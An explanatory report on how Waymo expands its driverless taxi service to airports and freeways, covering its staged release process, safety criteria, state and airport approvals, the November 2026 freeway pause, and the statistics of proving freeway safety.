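# Waymo's move to freeway driving and airport service

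## How Waymo widens where its cars may drive, and who must agree

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. The company started in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project, now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has carried passengers around Phoenix since 2017. By January 2026 it was providing more than 450,000 paid trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to a California regulator. The public service ran on city streets at first. Waymo began adding airports in 2022 and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then stopped all freeway rides in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

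A driverless taxi may drive itself only on the roads, at the speeds and hours, and in the weather that its maker and the regulators allow. These limits define its operating domain, which engineers and lawyers call the "operational design domain". Some of them come from hardware. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a company paper, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) point out that a car at highway speed needs sensors that reach further ahead than a car on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. Evidence from one kind of road therefore applies only partly to another.

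Waymo calls a trip rider-only when the car has no human driver or safety operator in it. In testing, a trained person behind the wheel, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist, can take over at any moment. A rider-only car instead has remote assistants, who can respond to the software's queries about a confusing scene, suggest a course or tell the car to pull over, but cannot steer it. Webb and colleagues write that the car needs no remote help with anything safety-critical or urgent, so at freeway speed the software handles almost everything.

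### From the simulator to any rider

Webb and colleagues describe a basic sequence of manual driving, then automated driving with a specialist, then driverless operation. Waymo (2023) explained that in a new region, human specialists first drive a small fleet that is closed to the public. These drives supply maps and recordings of local traffic, and Waymo uses the recordings in its simulator.

Simulation lets engineers try the software on thousands of situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. In one set of tests, another road user causes a conflict, and Waymo compares the software's response with that of a modelled human driver who is sober and watching the road. But a simulator contains only situations that somebody recorded or thought of, and the other drivers in it behave according to a model's assumptions. It may also misrepresent the car itself. Engineers can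 check for this on a closed course, for example by comparing the real car's stopping distance under hard braking with the simulated one.

Testing on public roads with a specialist aboard exposes the software to situations nobody thought to stage. Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* mentions a duck on a leash, cyclists with stop signs on their backs and a riderless motorcycle passing at 70 mph. When the specialist takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise, and any simulated crash counts towards the predicted collision rate. This is slower and more expensive than pure simulation, but the results are much more believable because the software was driving for nearly all of the distance. Such testing still can't fully show what happens when a driverless car gets stuck, because the person at the wheel soon gets the car moving again.

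The staff-only stage closes that gap. Only Waymo employees may take rider-only trips on the new kind of road or at the new place, and the company can see whether the car reaches a safe stop after a fault, how long it blocks a lane, and whether remote assistance is adequate. Employees also report on the ride itself. Webb and colleagues say that removing the specialist gets the closest scrutiny of any step, because the specialist was one of the safeguards. During this stage, the cars still share the road with drivers who don't work for Waymo.

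Waymo next opens rides to selected members of the public, then to everyone. This mostly adds miles. If a hazard occurs on average once in a million miles, 100,000 miles of staff trips have about a one-in-ten chance of encountering it, while a fleet that drives a million miles a week will encounter it about once a week. Some failures will therefore appear only after the public starts riding, however careful the earlier stages were.

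Waymo runs this sequence separately for each place, kind of road and vehicle, so one city can be at several stages at once. In Dallas, Waymo opened its street service to everyone after carrying nearly 150,000 riders from an interest list. It was then still running driverless tests at the terminals of Love Field airport and was about to begin driverless tests on freeways, which it called the final step before public riders. A new vehicle also goes back to an earlier stage. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo was driving its Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a specialist to validate them before removing the driver.

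In principle, Waymo has reason to move to the next step if the car has performed as well as the company predicted, and to go back if it has not or if a hazard has appeared that nobody had accepted. Webb and colleagues write that if a review does not show that the car is ready, Waymo delays the step while it deals with the problem. Once cars are in service, engineers on call around the clock can restrict all or part of the fleet, and a committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams decides what else to do.

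### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo must formally decide whether to approve each new software release, new vehicle or significant widening of the operating domain. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive engineering meaning that some risk remains but is low enough to accept. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the twelve criteria Waymo uses to apply this standard.

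Three of the twelve concern engineering: an analysis of hazards from faults and foreseeable misuse, an assessment of cybersecurity, and checks that the system meets its written requirements. Six concern driving:

- how well the software avoids collisions that others provoke, against the modelled attentive human;
- predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark;
- improper stops, strandings and slowing, including near high-speed routes;
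- compliance with the rules of the road;
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists;
- performance in situations with a high potential for injury.

The remaining three deal with problems that have already surfaced. Waymo rates each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, tracks every risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation, and monitors the fleet in service for new sources of harm. It separately reviews whether its operations and incident teams can support the release, and Favarò and colleagues give expansion from surface streets to freeways as an example of what those teams must be ready for.

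People have to weigh the evidence because, according to Favarò and colleagues, a fully numerical total of the risk is not currently achievable. The owner of each method writes a report, a Steering Committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, though single events have blocked a release or led Waymo to restrict one already on the road.

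The Safety Board also decides how a release goes out. It can exclude some conditions from the domain, send the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total miles and divide those miles between cities. The cap is a simple way to limit harm from faults that nobody has found yet. Expected harm is the rate of harm per mile times the miles driven, so halving the miles halves the expected harm.

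The criteria, the chain of decision and many of the methods are public, but the pass marks are not. Favarò and colleagues leave out all targets and numerical benchmarks because, they say, industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, though they point to other Waymo papers on how the company sets some of them. Webb and colleagues call the specific collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics proprietary. An outsider can therefore judge whether Waymo's criteria are sensible, but not whether a given release passed narrowly or easily, or how many trouble-free miles Waymo requires before ending a staff-only stage. The people who check the process are independent of those who run it, but they are also Waymo employees.

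Crash records offer a partial check afterwards. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) reported that its cars were involved in serious-injury collisions 11 times less often than human drivers. According to the January 2026 filing, however, the company's published comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets, so it was not direct evidence about freeways.

The missing thresholds are not unique to Waymo. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that participants struggled to define "safe enough" and reported no generally effective solution. Even if Waymo published its numbers, there would be no agreed standard to compare them with.

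### Who else must agree

California splits the decision between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive, and issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning operation outside a testing programme. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV's current rules, requires a company to amend its deployment permit before it adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. To amend the permit for an ordinary car, the company needs at least 25,000 autonomous test miles in the intended domain and an updated safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Cities receive written notice and a list of the roads before deployment begins, but the rules do not require their consent.

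Waymo can easily meet the mileage requirement. It drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. That averages about 61,000 miles a day, so its fleet could cover the minimum in less than a day. The safety case must therefore be the main test, and the DMV may review it with outside experts.

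Waymo's own permit also shows that a formal domain may reveal little about daily service. The domain that the DMV approved in March 2025, under the older rules, already included freeways, all speed limits and all hours. Waymo chose to operate within narrower limits, which it reserved the right to adjust for some or all of its cars at any time. As far as the DMV permit was concerned, Waymo could therefore choose when to offer the public rides on California freeways.

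The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. When a service change materially affects Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan, which covers matters such as rider support and emergency response, commission staff must approve the new version, and anyone may protest within 20 days. Approval times vary. Waymo filed for one expansion on 26 March 2025, and the commission granted it on 19 May (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003*, 2025). For San Diego, the DMV approved the wider area in November 2025, and *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported the final approval in August 2026.

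Arizona requires much less than California. A company must send the state a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that its cars can obey traffic law and bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails. It does not need an amendment to add a new type of road, as it does in California, so it can largely decide for itself how to stage an expansion.

In any state, Waymo also needs permission from each airport it serves. Airports control the roads and kerbs at their terminals and decide which commercial vehicles may pick up passengers there, so an airport can turn away a company that holds every state permit. In November 2026, Waymo had finished test runs to and from Orlando's airport and was waiting for the airport's approval, according to WFTV's *Waymo completes test runs at Orlando International Airport* (2026).

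The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts mostly after the fact and does not license driverless services in advance. It requires companies to report crashes, can open investigations, and oversees recalls. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which for Waymo is usually new software. In California, a company must send the DMV a copy of any defect report the day it files the report with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend cars covered by an open recall of their driving system.

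California adopted a wider set of rules on 28 April 2026, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). One change addresses the lack of a driver for police to ticket. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that from 1 July officers could issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", to which the company must respond within 72 hours. The Assembly briefing notes that the notice carries no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV would do with it. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, was less troubled by the lack of a fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, he argued that a few hundred dollars mean little to a big company, that keeping a count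 of violations may be enough motivation, and that what matters is what happens after a notice.

Local emergency officials can restrict the cars more immediately through emergency geofencing. They send a company an electronic message that marks off an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The company must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 had shown why these rules might matter. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one call to the company was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly briefing.

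The April rules also let the DMV restrict a company's operations, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can reduce the size of a fleet, limit its hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has fixed the problem.

### Dates

- August 2022: Waymo announces that it is beginning to drive at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport, with a specialist aboard.
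- January 2024: Waymo announces rider-only freeway trips for staff in Phoenix, in Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024).
- March 2025: The California DMV approves a Waymo domain that includes freeways.
- November 2025: Freeways open to some public riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and kerbside service starts at San Jose airport, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025).
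- 14 October 2026: San Antonio opens to everyone, airport included, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).
- 22 October 2026: McCarthy, in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*, reports the addition of that airport.
- 11 November 2026: The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, a step reported in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).
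- 17 November 2026: Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports a pause in all five areas with freeway service.

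## Airport service, from Phoenix Sky Harbor to other cities

Airport service adds few new kinds of road to Waymo's operating domain, but stopping at a terminal is difficult. A driverless taxi can often choose a legal gap near its rider on a city street, whereas at a busy terminal many drivers want the same stretch of kerb at once. Some double-park or pull out suddenly, travellers step between the cars with their bags, and staff may direct traffic by hand in ways that contradict the signs and lane markings. Waymo's *Making air travel more convenient at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (2022) mentions two of these difficulties: pedestrians carrying all sorts of luggage, and driving habits peculiar to airports.

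The rider and the car also have to reach the same door at nearly the same time. Waymo's help page for riders, *Phoenix airport service*, directs them to south door 8, on the outer kerb of level 1, at Terminals 3 and 4. Airport rules let the car wait there for only four minutes, so a traveller who is still at the baggage belt or has come out of the wrong door can easily miss it. A human driver might ring the rider or ask a traffic officer for another minute, but a driverless car that overstays takes up space that the next car needs.

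Most of the difficulty of airport service lies in the last few hundred metres of the trip. Benjamin Clark, a University of Oregon professor who studies how autonomous cars affect cities, told Skift (2022) that airports are predictable and that a city has more obstacles than a highway trip to the airport. But he was talking about the drive there, and Waymo's public service did not use highways in 2022.

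Airport trips are worth the effort because there are so many of them. A Sky Harbor spokeswoman told Skift that the airport generated between 11,000 and 14,000 ride-hail trips a day, plus up to 1,400 by taxi. Hawkins (2022) reported in *Waymo’s robotaxis are now making passenger trips to the Phoenix airport*, an article for The Verge, that Waymo put airport trips at about 20% of all rides with human-driven services. Hawkins considered them a potentially lucrative opportunity when driverless-car companies were under intense pressure to earn revenue. Customers also have a reason to keep using Uber or Lyft if a taxi service cannot take them to the airport.

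### Sky Harbor, step by step

Waymo started driving at Sky Harbor in May 2022, with its own employees as passengers and an autonomous specialist at the wheel. The cars stopped around the 44th Street station of the Sky Train rather than at the terminals, which are about five minutes away on the free train. Waymo said the specialist would be there at first to help it learn from the airport's busy roads and crowded parking lots.

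That November, Waymo opened the service to its Trusted Testers, members of the public who had joined a waiting list and signed non-disclosure agreements. They could ride between the station and downtown Phoenix at any hour, with a specialist still aboard. Waymo wanted their comments before a wider launch and expected to remove the specialist within weeks. Phoenix Sky Harbor also said the specialist would leave the car before the general public began to get access.

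By 16 December 2022, about six weeks later, anyone could take a rider-only trip between downtown and the station, and Phoenix's mayor, Kate Gallego, had arrived in a Waymo car to launch the service, according to Phoenix Sky Harbor (2022). Waymo (2022) mentioned its usual collision-avoidance tests in its announcement but gave no results for the airport.

Six weeks was quick, but Waymo had also been shortening the move from limited testing to rider-only trips elsewhere. Saswat Panigrahi, its product chief, told reporters that the move had taken three years in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, about a year in San Francisco and six months in downtown Phoenix (Hawkins, 2022, *Waymo’s driverless robotaxis are now doing airport trips in Phoenix*). The cars arriving at Sky Harbor also used streets close to an area where Waymo already ran a driverless service.

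Waymo began its first kerbside service a year later, in December 2023, at Terminals 3 and 4, for selected riders between 10 pm and 6 am. The Queen Creek Sun Times reported that Waymo was still testing the complex driving environment and planned to open the kerb to all riders in the coming months, and eventually at all hours. Terminal kerbs are usually emptier overnight, so the cars could deal with the real doors, signs and lanes in lighter traffic. During the day, and for other riders at any hour, the service still stopped at the 44th Street station or at a second station on 24th Street. Chad Makovsky, the airport's aviation director, said the first year of the partnership had allowed the airport to develop confidence in the technology.

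By June 2024, the public could use Waymo at the terminals overnight, according to Waymo's *Largest Autonomous Ride-Hail Territory in US Now Even Larger*. Waymo employees had just gained access around the clock. Driverless cars had already been picking up the public at the same kerb for six months, so Waymo evidently considered daytime service different enough to need its own staff-only trial.

Waymo lifted the last restriction on hours on 27 August 2024, when it opened the terminals to public riders day and night, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. This was 20 months after the first public rider-only trips to the station and more than two years after the first drives with a specialist.

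### San José and San Francisco

San José Mineta International Airport became the second major US airport with Waymo service, and the first in California, on 12 November 2025. The cars served the Ground Transportation Centers at both terminals from the start, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*, with no earlier period of public service at a remote station. Tech Brew (2025) had reported in September that Waymo planned to begin both the San José and San Francisco airport services with employees only.

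By then Waymo had been offering round-the-clock kerbside trips in Phoenix for more than a year. San José's leaders also welcomed the service. The mayor, Matt Mahan, looked forward to showing the cars to visitors coming for the Super Bowl and the World Cup in 2026, and the city manager called the launch a sign of the city's commitment to innovation.

San Francisco International Airport (SFO) was much harder to get into. Hawkins, in *Waymo is finally starting passenger trips at SFO*, described more than three years of rocky negotiations. Citing The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, Hawkins wrote that these included rejections, a "harshly worded" cease-and-desist letter and contentious contract talks. Waymo needed a permit even to map the airport's roads, and it received one in March 2025. The City of San Francisco announced a testing and operations permit that September. SFO (2026)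 listed its phases:

1. Waymo tests the cars with a trained specialist behind the wheel.
2. The cars drive themselves without one, carrying Waymo employees and designated airport staff.
3. Eligible Waymo customers take paid trips.

This is close to Waymo's usual order, but here the permit set it and the airport had to approve the start of paid service. Airport staff also rode in the cars during the second phase, which gave SFO some first-hand experience of the service in addition to whatever Waymo reported. The state had a smaller role in this step. Waymo (2025) simply notified the California Public Utilities Commission by letter that it had the airport's authorisation, citing a condition of its state certificate.

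Paid trips at SFO began on 29 January 2026 for selected riders, with stops at the Rental Car Center instead of the terminals. Travellers take the AirTrain, the airport's automated train, between the two. Doug Yakel, an SFO spokesman, told Hawkins that this allowed the airport to "isolate" the cars from the busy terminals, much as Phoenix had done at first, and that SFO might ask for changes depending on how the pilot went. Waymo (2026) said it would admit all riders over the coming months and planned to serve other places, such as the terminals, later. In May 2026, however, *Autonomous Rides*, SFO's page for travellers, still described the service as limited to selected passengers and the Rental Car Center.

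Waymo was already serving terminal kerbs in Phoenix and San José when it began at SFO's rental-car building, less than three months after its San José launch. The remote stop was therefore probably due more to the airport's caution than to any fixed limit of the cars. SFO had some reason to be cautious, since it is one of the busiest airports in the country and its kerbs may well be harder to serve than San José's.

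### Which airports Waymo serves in late 2026

Waymo was serving at least six airports by November 2026 and had added three of them in about ten days in October. *Waymo Officially Begins Service At BNA* (Byrom, 2026) reports that Nashville came first, on 13 October, with service for selected riders. A day later Waymo opened its San Antonio service to everyone, including trips to the airport. McCarthy reported the Las Vegas launch the following week. Two more airports were at earlier stages when Waymo or the local press last described them.

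| Airport | Where the cars stop | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Sky Harbor | Kerb at Terminals 3 and 4; two Sky Train stations | Public service at all hours |
| San José | Ground Transportation Centers at both terminals | In service since November 2025 |
| San Francisco | Rental Car Center, a train ride from the terminals | Selected riders, as of May 2026 |
| Nashville | Ground Transportation Center, kerb D1 | Selected riders since October 2026 |
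| San Antonio | Location not given in the launch announcement | Open to everyone since October 2026 |
| Las Vegas | Marked zones at Terminals 1 and 3 | In service since October 2026 |
| Orlando | No public service yet | Tests finished; awaiting the airport's approval in November 2026 |
| Dallas Love Field | No public service yet | Rider-only tests at the terminals in August 2026 |

The Las Vegas airport set aside zones for autonomous vehicles on the ground level of both terminals, so the cars there should need to compete less with private drivers for a place to stop. Using a reserved zone is a narrower task than stopping wherever there is room on an ordinary kerb, so success there is weaker evidence of how the cars would perform at airports without such zones.

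Waymo's rival Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, was the first driverless service at the Las Vegas airport. In September 2026, it was the only driverless company with permission to operate there, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. Nevada's transport authority had recently approved Waymo to carry paying passengers in the area, but Waymo still needed the airport's agreement. An airport that can choose between several driverless companies has more power to set terms, such as where the cars may wait.

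### Press judgements, objections and safety figures

Hawkins's December 2022 article interpreted the Sky Harbor launch as a sign that Waymo was "willing to take on more risk" to strengthen the case for a driverless taxi business. An article by Hawkins the month before had described airport trips as a lucrative opportunity, but also warned of "embarrassing headlines" if the cars got confused and held up traffic. Together, the articles suggest that Waymo would accept some risk, at least to its reputation, to offer a valuable kind of trip.

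The commercial half of that reading holds up well, but the other half is weaker, because in 2022 the cars went to a train station and avoided the terminal kerbs, which make airport pickups difficult. Waymo took on most of that difficulty later, in stages. When it began serving the terminals at all hours in 2024, *Robots go to the airport*, a short item in The Verge, called airport pickups "pretty chaotic" and wished the robots good luck.

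By 2026, reporters were writing at least as much about whether airports would allow Waymo in as about whether its cars could handle the trip. *Waymo robotaxis are now giving rides to and from San Francisco* (Korosec, 2026) introduced the SFO launch as the end of years of negotiations and false starts. Electrek called the stop at the rental-car building "a bit of a caveat" and noted that airports often have agreements with taxi services, which a newcomer has to work around. Airport taxi drivers therefore have a direct stake in the terms on which Waymo enters.

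In 2024, before Waymo reached SFO, public officials in San Mateo County, where the airport lies, and in Los Angeles County warned that stalled Waymo cars could block firefighters and police. Waymo temporarily paused its expansion plans in California afterwards, according to Cai (2025), in *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*. Stalled cars are also a concern at a terminal, where one can hold up a lane that many others need. Yakel defended the SFO launch by pointing to its "careful, deliberate approach" and to the airport's freedom to keep making changes. Keeping the cars at the Rental Car Center protects the terminal roads from stalled cars, but it doesn't show how the cars would behave on those roads.

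In December 2023, Waymo reported that its Sky Harbor service had provided tens of thousands of rides in its first year, was providing more than a thousand a week, and had an average rating of about 4.7 out of 5. A thousand rides a week was a little over 1% of the airport's ride-hail traffic, based on the airport's 2022 estimate. By August 2024, the total had passed 100,000 trips. Waymo's figures, released with its Sky Harbor launches, measure demand and satisfaction. They give little indication of safety and don't include how often cars hit something, blocked a lane or failed to collect their rider at the airport.

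Waymo's usual measure, collisions per million miles, would not fill this gap very well because a car covers almost no distance at the kerb. A rate per pickup would be more useful, but even 100,000 trips is a modest sample for rare failures. If a failure never occurred in that many trips, we could be about 95% confident only that it happens less than once in 33,000 trips. At that rate, a service carrying all of Sky Harbor's ride-hail passengers could have one such failure every two or three days.

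## Opening freeways, first to staff and then to the public

Ordinary freeway driving is simpler than city driving. Cars enter only by ramps, barriers usually separate the two directions, and there are no intersections and very few pedestrians or cyclists. Google's project drove on freeways with safety drivers for years. Yet Waymo had been carrying passengers around Phoenix for eight years before it offered the public a freeway trip there. The hard part is handling rare emergencies, which happen at high speed and often far from a safe place to stop. Engineers also have few real examples of them to learn from.

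### What changes at 65 mph

A car braking at a constant rate a from a speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. Hard braking on a dry road is about 7 m/s², so a car needs about 13 m to stop from 30 mph and about 60 m from 65 mph. It also has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph, because both kinetic energy and braking distance grow with the square of speed.

In practice the car needs more room than this. At 65 mph, it covers about 15 m in every half-second before the brakes take hold. It should also avoid braking so hard that the driver behind runs into it, and at a gentler 3 m/s² the braking distance is about 140 m. The sensors therefore have to detect a stationary car or a fallen ladder from well over 100 m away, and the software has to decide quickly whether to brake for it.

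Crashes at speed are also worse. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving cars capable of driving themselves and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 14% of crashes in which the automated car was stationary and 55% of those in which it was going at least 45 mph.

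A driverless taxi that can't work out how to proceed on a city street can usually pull over, or at worst stop in its lane and hold up traffic. On a freeway, the shoulder may be narrow, occupied or missing, and a car stopped in a lane is an obstacle to drivers approaching at 65 mph. Remote assistants can give little immediate help, since even a short exchange might take ten seconds, and a car at that speed travels 290 m in that time. A passenger who gets out is in even more danger. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance of serious injury above 75% for a pedestrian hit by a car at more than 60 mph.

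Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, also used 2023 police records from five urban areas to identify which kinds of freeway crashes are common and which are deadly. Rear-end collisions made up 45–53% of police-reported crashes, and sideways collisions between vehicles another 20–35%. Pedestrians were involved in 1% or less. Among fatal crashes, the share involving pedestrians rose to 9–21%, while rear-end collisions fell to 9–23%. A test fleet can therefore gain plenty of experience with ordinary freeway conflicts while almost never encountering the situations most likely to kill someone.

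### From staff trips to public riders

On 8 January 2024, Waymo announced its first rider-only freeway trips, for employees in Phoenix. It based its case on millions of miles that its heavy trucks and cars had driven on freeways with a specialist aboard, on simulation and structured tests, and on the safety framework it had already used to launch its street service. It had also increased its freeway testing with passenger cars over the previous year.

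Waymo didn't say how many of those miles the trucks had driven. A truck meets the same merging traffic and debris as a taxi, so its miles help show whether the software can interpret freeway conditions. They are weaker evidence of how a car brakes or swerves, because a car is much lighter and its sensors are mounted lower.

California regulators approved freeway service in March 2024, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site. San Mateo and Los Angeles counties raised concerns about stalled cars that year, but the state did not address them, even in part, until its emergency geofencing rules of April 2026.

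Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California 20 months after the approval. It had started staff trips on Los Angeles freeways in January 2025, and employees and guests also rode on freeways around San Francisco. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes tests on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads that covered system failures, crashes and the change from freeway to street. Because real emergencies were scarce, engineers varied the car's behaviour, other drivers' actions and the surroundings in simulated situations. The company also worked out procedures with highway patrols.

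Waymo's engineers were confident in this preparation. One of them, Pierre Kreitmann, told reporters that the team had studied the different cases deeply and "made sure the Waymo driver can handle them all" (Axios, *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*, 2025). He overstated what the cars could handle. Waymo paused freeway driving six months later, after several cars drove into construction closures (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

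Waymo opened freeway trips to the public on 12 November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It admitted a limited number of riders at first, and others could register their interest in its app. The admitted riders did not get a freeway route on every trip, but Waymo told KQED that it could match them with one when the route was "meaningfully faster".

In its announcement, Waymo cited "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and guests, comprehensive testing, operational preparation and close work with safety officials. Outsiders could examine only the general method. Waymo had published its release criteria and, three months before the launch, the human freeway crash rates in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. It did not give the exact number of freeway miles, the crashes or stranded cars in those miles, or any test results.

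Miami came next. *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami* (Dahlberg, 2026) reported that the service opened there to selected riders in January 2026, covering 60 square miles and staying off the highways. On 15 April, Waymo opened it to everyone and began to add freeways. WLRN's *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026) listed I-95 and the Dolphin and Palmetto expressways. The headline slightly overstated access, because Waymo told riders in its announcement, in CleanTechnica's *Florida’s New Way to Ride* (2026), to ask in the app if they wanted to be among the first on the highways.

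Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Miami less than three months after its first public rides there. In Phoenix, the step from staff freeway trips to public ones alone took 22 months. Some acceleration makes sense, since Waymo already had experience from three regions. But freeways differ from place to place. Scanlon and colleagues found that crashes in which an airbag went off were 2.9 times as frequent per mile on Atlanta's freeways as on Phoenix's, and their study did not cover Miami.

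Austin was further behind, although Waymo had named it in November 2025 as one of the next places for freeway driving. As of 28 April 2026, Waymo was still testing there with specialists at the wheel and had no timeline to share, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026).

### Shorter trips and a lead over rivals

Waymo's main argument for driving on freeways was that it would save time. In January 2024, it said that a trip from Sky Harbor airport to northern Scottsdale could be "50% faster" on the AZ-101 freeway than on city streets. An hour's trip would take 30 minutes if that means half the time, or 40 minutes if it means a 50% higher average speed. Either would be a large saving, but Waymo chose the example, and many shorter trips would gain nothing from a freeway.

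Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) called the public launch a turning point that cemented Waymo's position as a leading American robotaxi company. It pointed out that ordinary taxis and ride-hail drivers could already use freeways, which had put Waymo at a disadvantage. Rivals were also testing on highways, and some charged for rides, but they kept a person in the car. Tesla, for example, still used a human monitor.

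As a business judgement, this seems right. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, also considered how the rides would feel. Passengers in a driverless car give up control, Mawakana said, and that may worry them more at 65 mph than at lower speeds. The launch does not seem hasty, since staff had been taking trips for nearly two years, but that does not settle whether the public had enough evidence to judge its safety.

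### How much a clean record would prove

Freeways are safer per mile than other roads when humans drive, so a driverless car has a higher standard to meet there. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* cites federal figures of 0.59 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on US freeways in 2023, compared with 1.60 on surface streets.

If a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of r per mile, its chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So after N miles with no fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Lowering that bound to 0.59 per 100 million miles would take roughly 510 million freeway miles without a fatal crash, or almost ten years at a million freeway miles a week.

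Waymo has said only that it drove "millions" of freeway miles before the public launch. If that means 10 million miles with no fatal crash, the upper bound on the rate is 30 per 100 million miles, or about 50 times the human rate. Average human drivers would have about a 94% chance of covering the same distance without a death. Even if all 271.3 million rider-only miles that Waymo had reported by June 2026 had been on freeways without a death, the upper bound would still be nearly twice the human rate.

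This calculation mixes two measures, because the federal rate counts people killed, while researchers usually count Waymo's vehicles in fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues also calculated freeway rates by vehicle, ranging from 5 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles in Phoenix to 14 in Atlanta. At those rates, the fleet would need about 600 million or 210 million miles, respectively, without a fatal crash, still far more than "millions".

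Scanlon and colleagues asked how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement over human drivers. The distance depends on the kind of crash and on how much better the fleet really is.

| Freeway crashes | If the fleet has 25% fewer | If the fleet has 75% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by police | 21–75 million miles | 1.8–6.5 million miles |
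| Fatal | 8.4–21.4 billion miles | 0.7–1.9 billion miles |

No company could prove a lower death rate before opening freeways to the public, so demanding that of Waymo would be unreasonable. But a few million miles may be enough to show a lower rate of ordinary crashes, if the improvement is large. Waymo could probably have published an informative early comparison in November 2025, or at least its freeway miles and crash count.

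Such a comparison would have had limits. Scanlon and colleagues advise against measuring safety with police-reported crashes, because human drivers don't report many minor ones. They prefer outcomes such as airbag deployments. They also warn that a good record in minor crashes does not predict the record in severe ones, because the two groups involve different kinds of crash.

Simulation can fill part of this gap. Waymo says it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A similar study of fatal freeway crashes would be more relevant to the new service, particularly if it included pedestrians and wrong-way drivers.

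### What Waymo's crash figures cover

Waymo's latest comparison runs to June 2026 and covers Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. It gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for one.

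The human benchmark still leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has only "limited miles on freeways" and will separate freeways from other roads once it has enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It doesn't make clear whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway trips. If they do, the comparison overstates Waymo's safety advantage, because it measures some miles on safer roads against the crash rate of more dangerous ones. The effect is probably small. If 5% of the miles were on freeways, where human drivers have roughly half as many injury crashes per mile, a fair benchmark would be about 2.5% lower, and the 82% reduction in injury crashes would become about 81.5%.

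The same reductions may not apply on freeways, because nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided would have been collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 of these crashes, while its own cars had 15. That difference accounts for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided.

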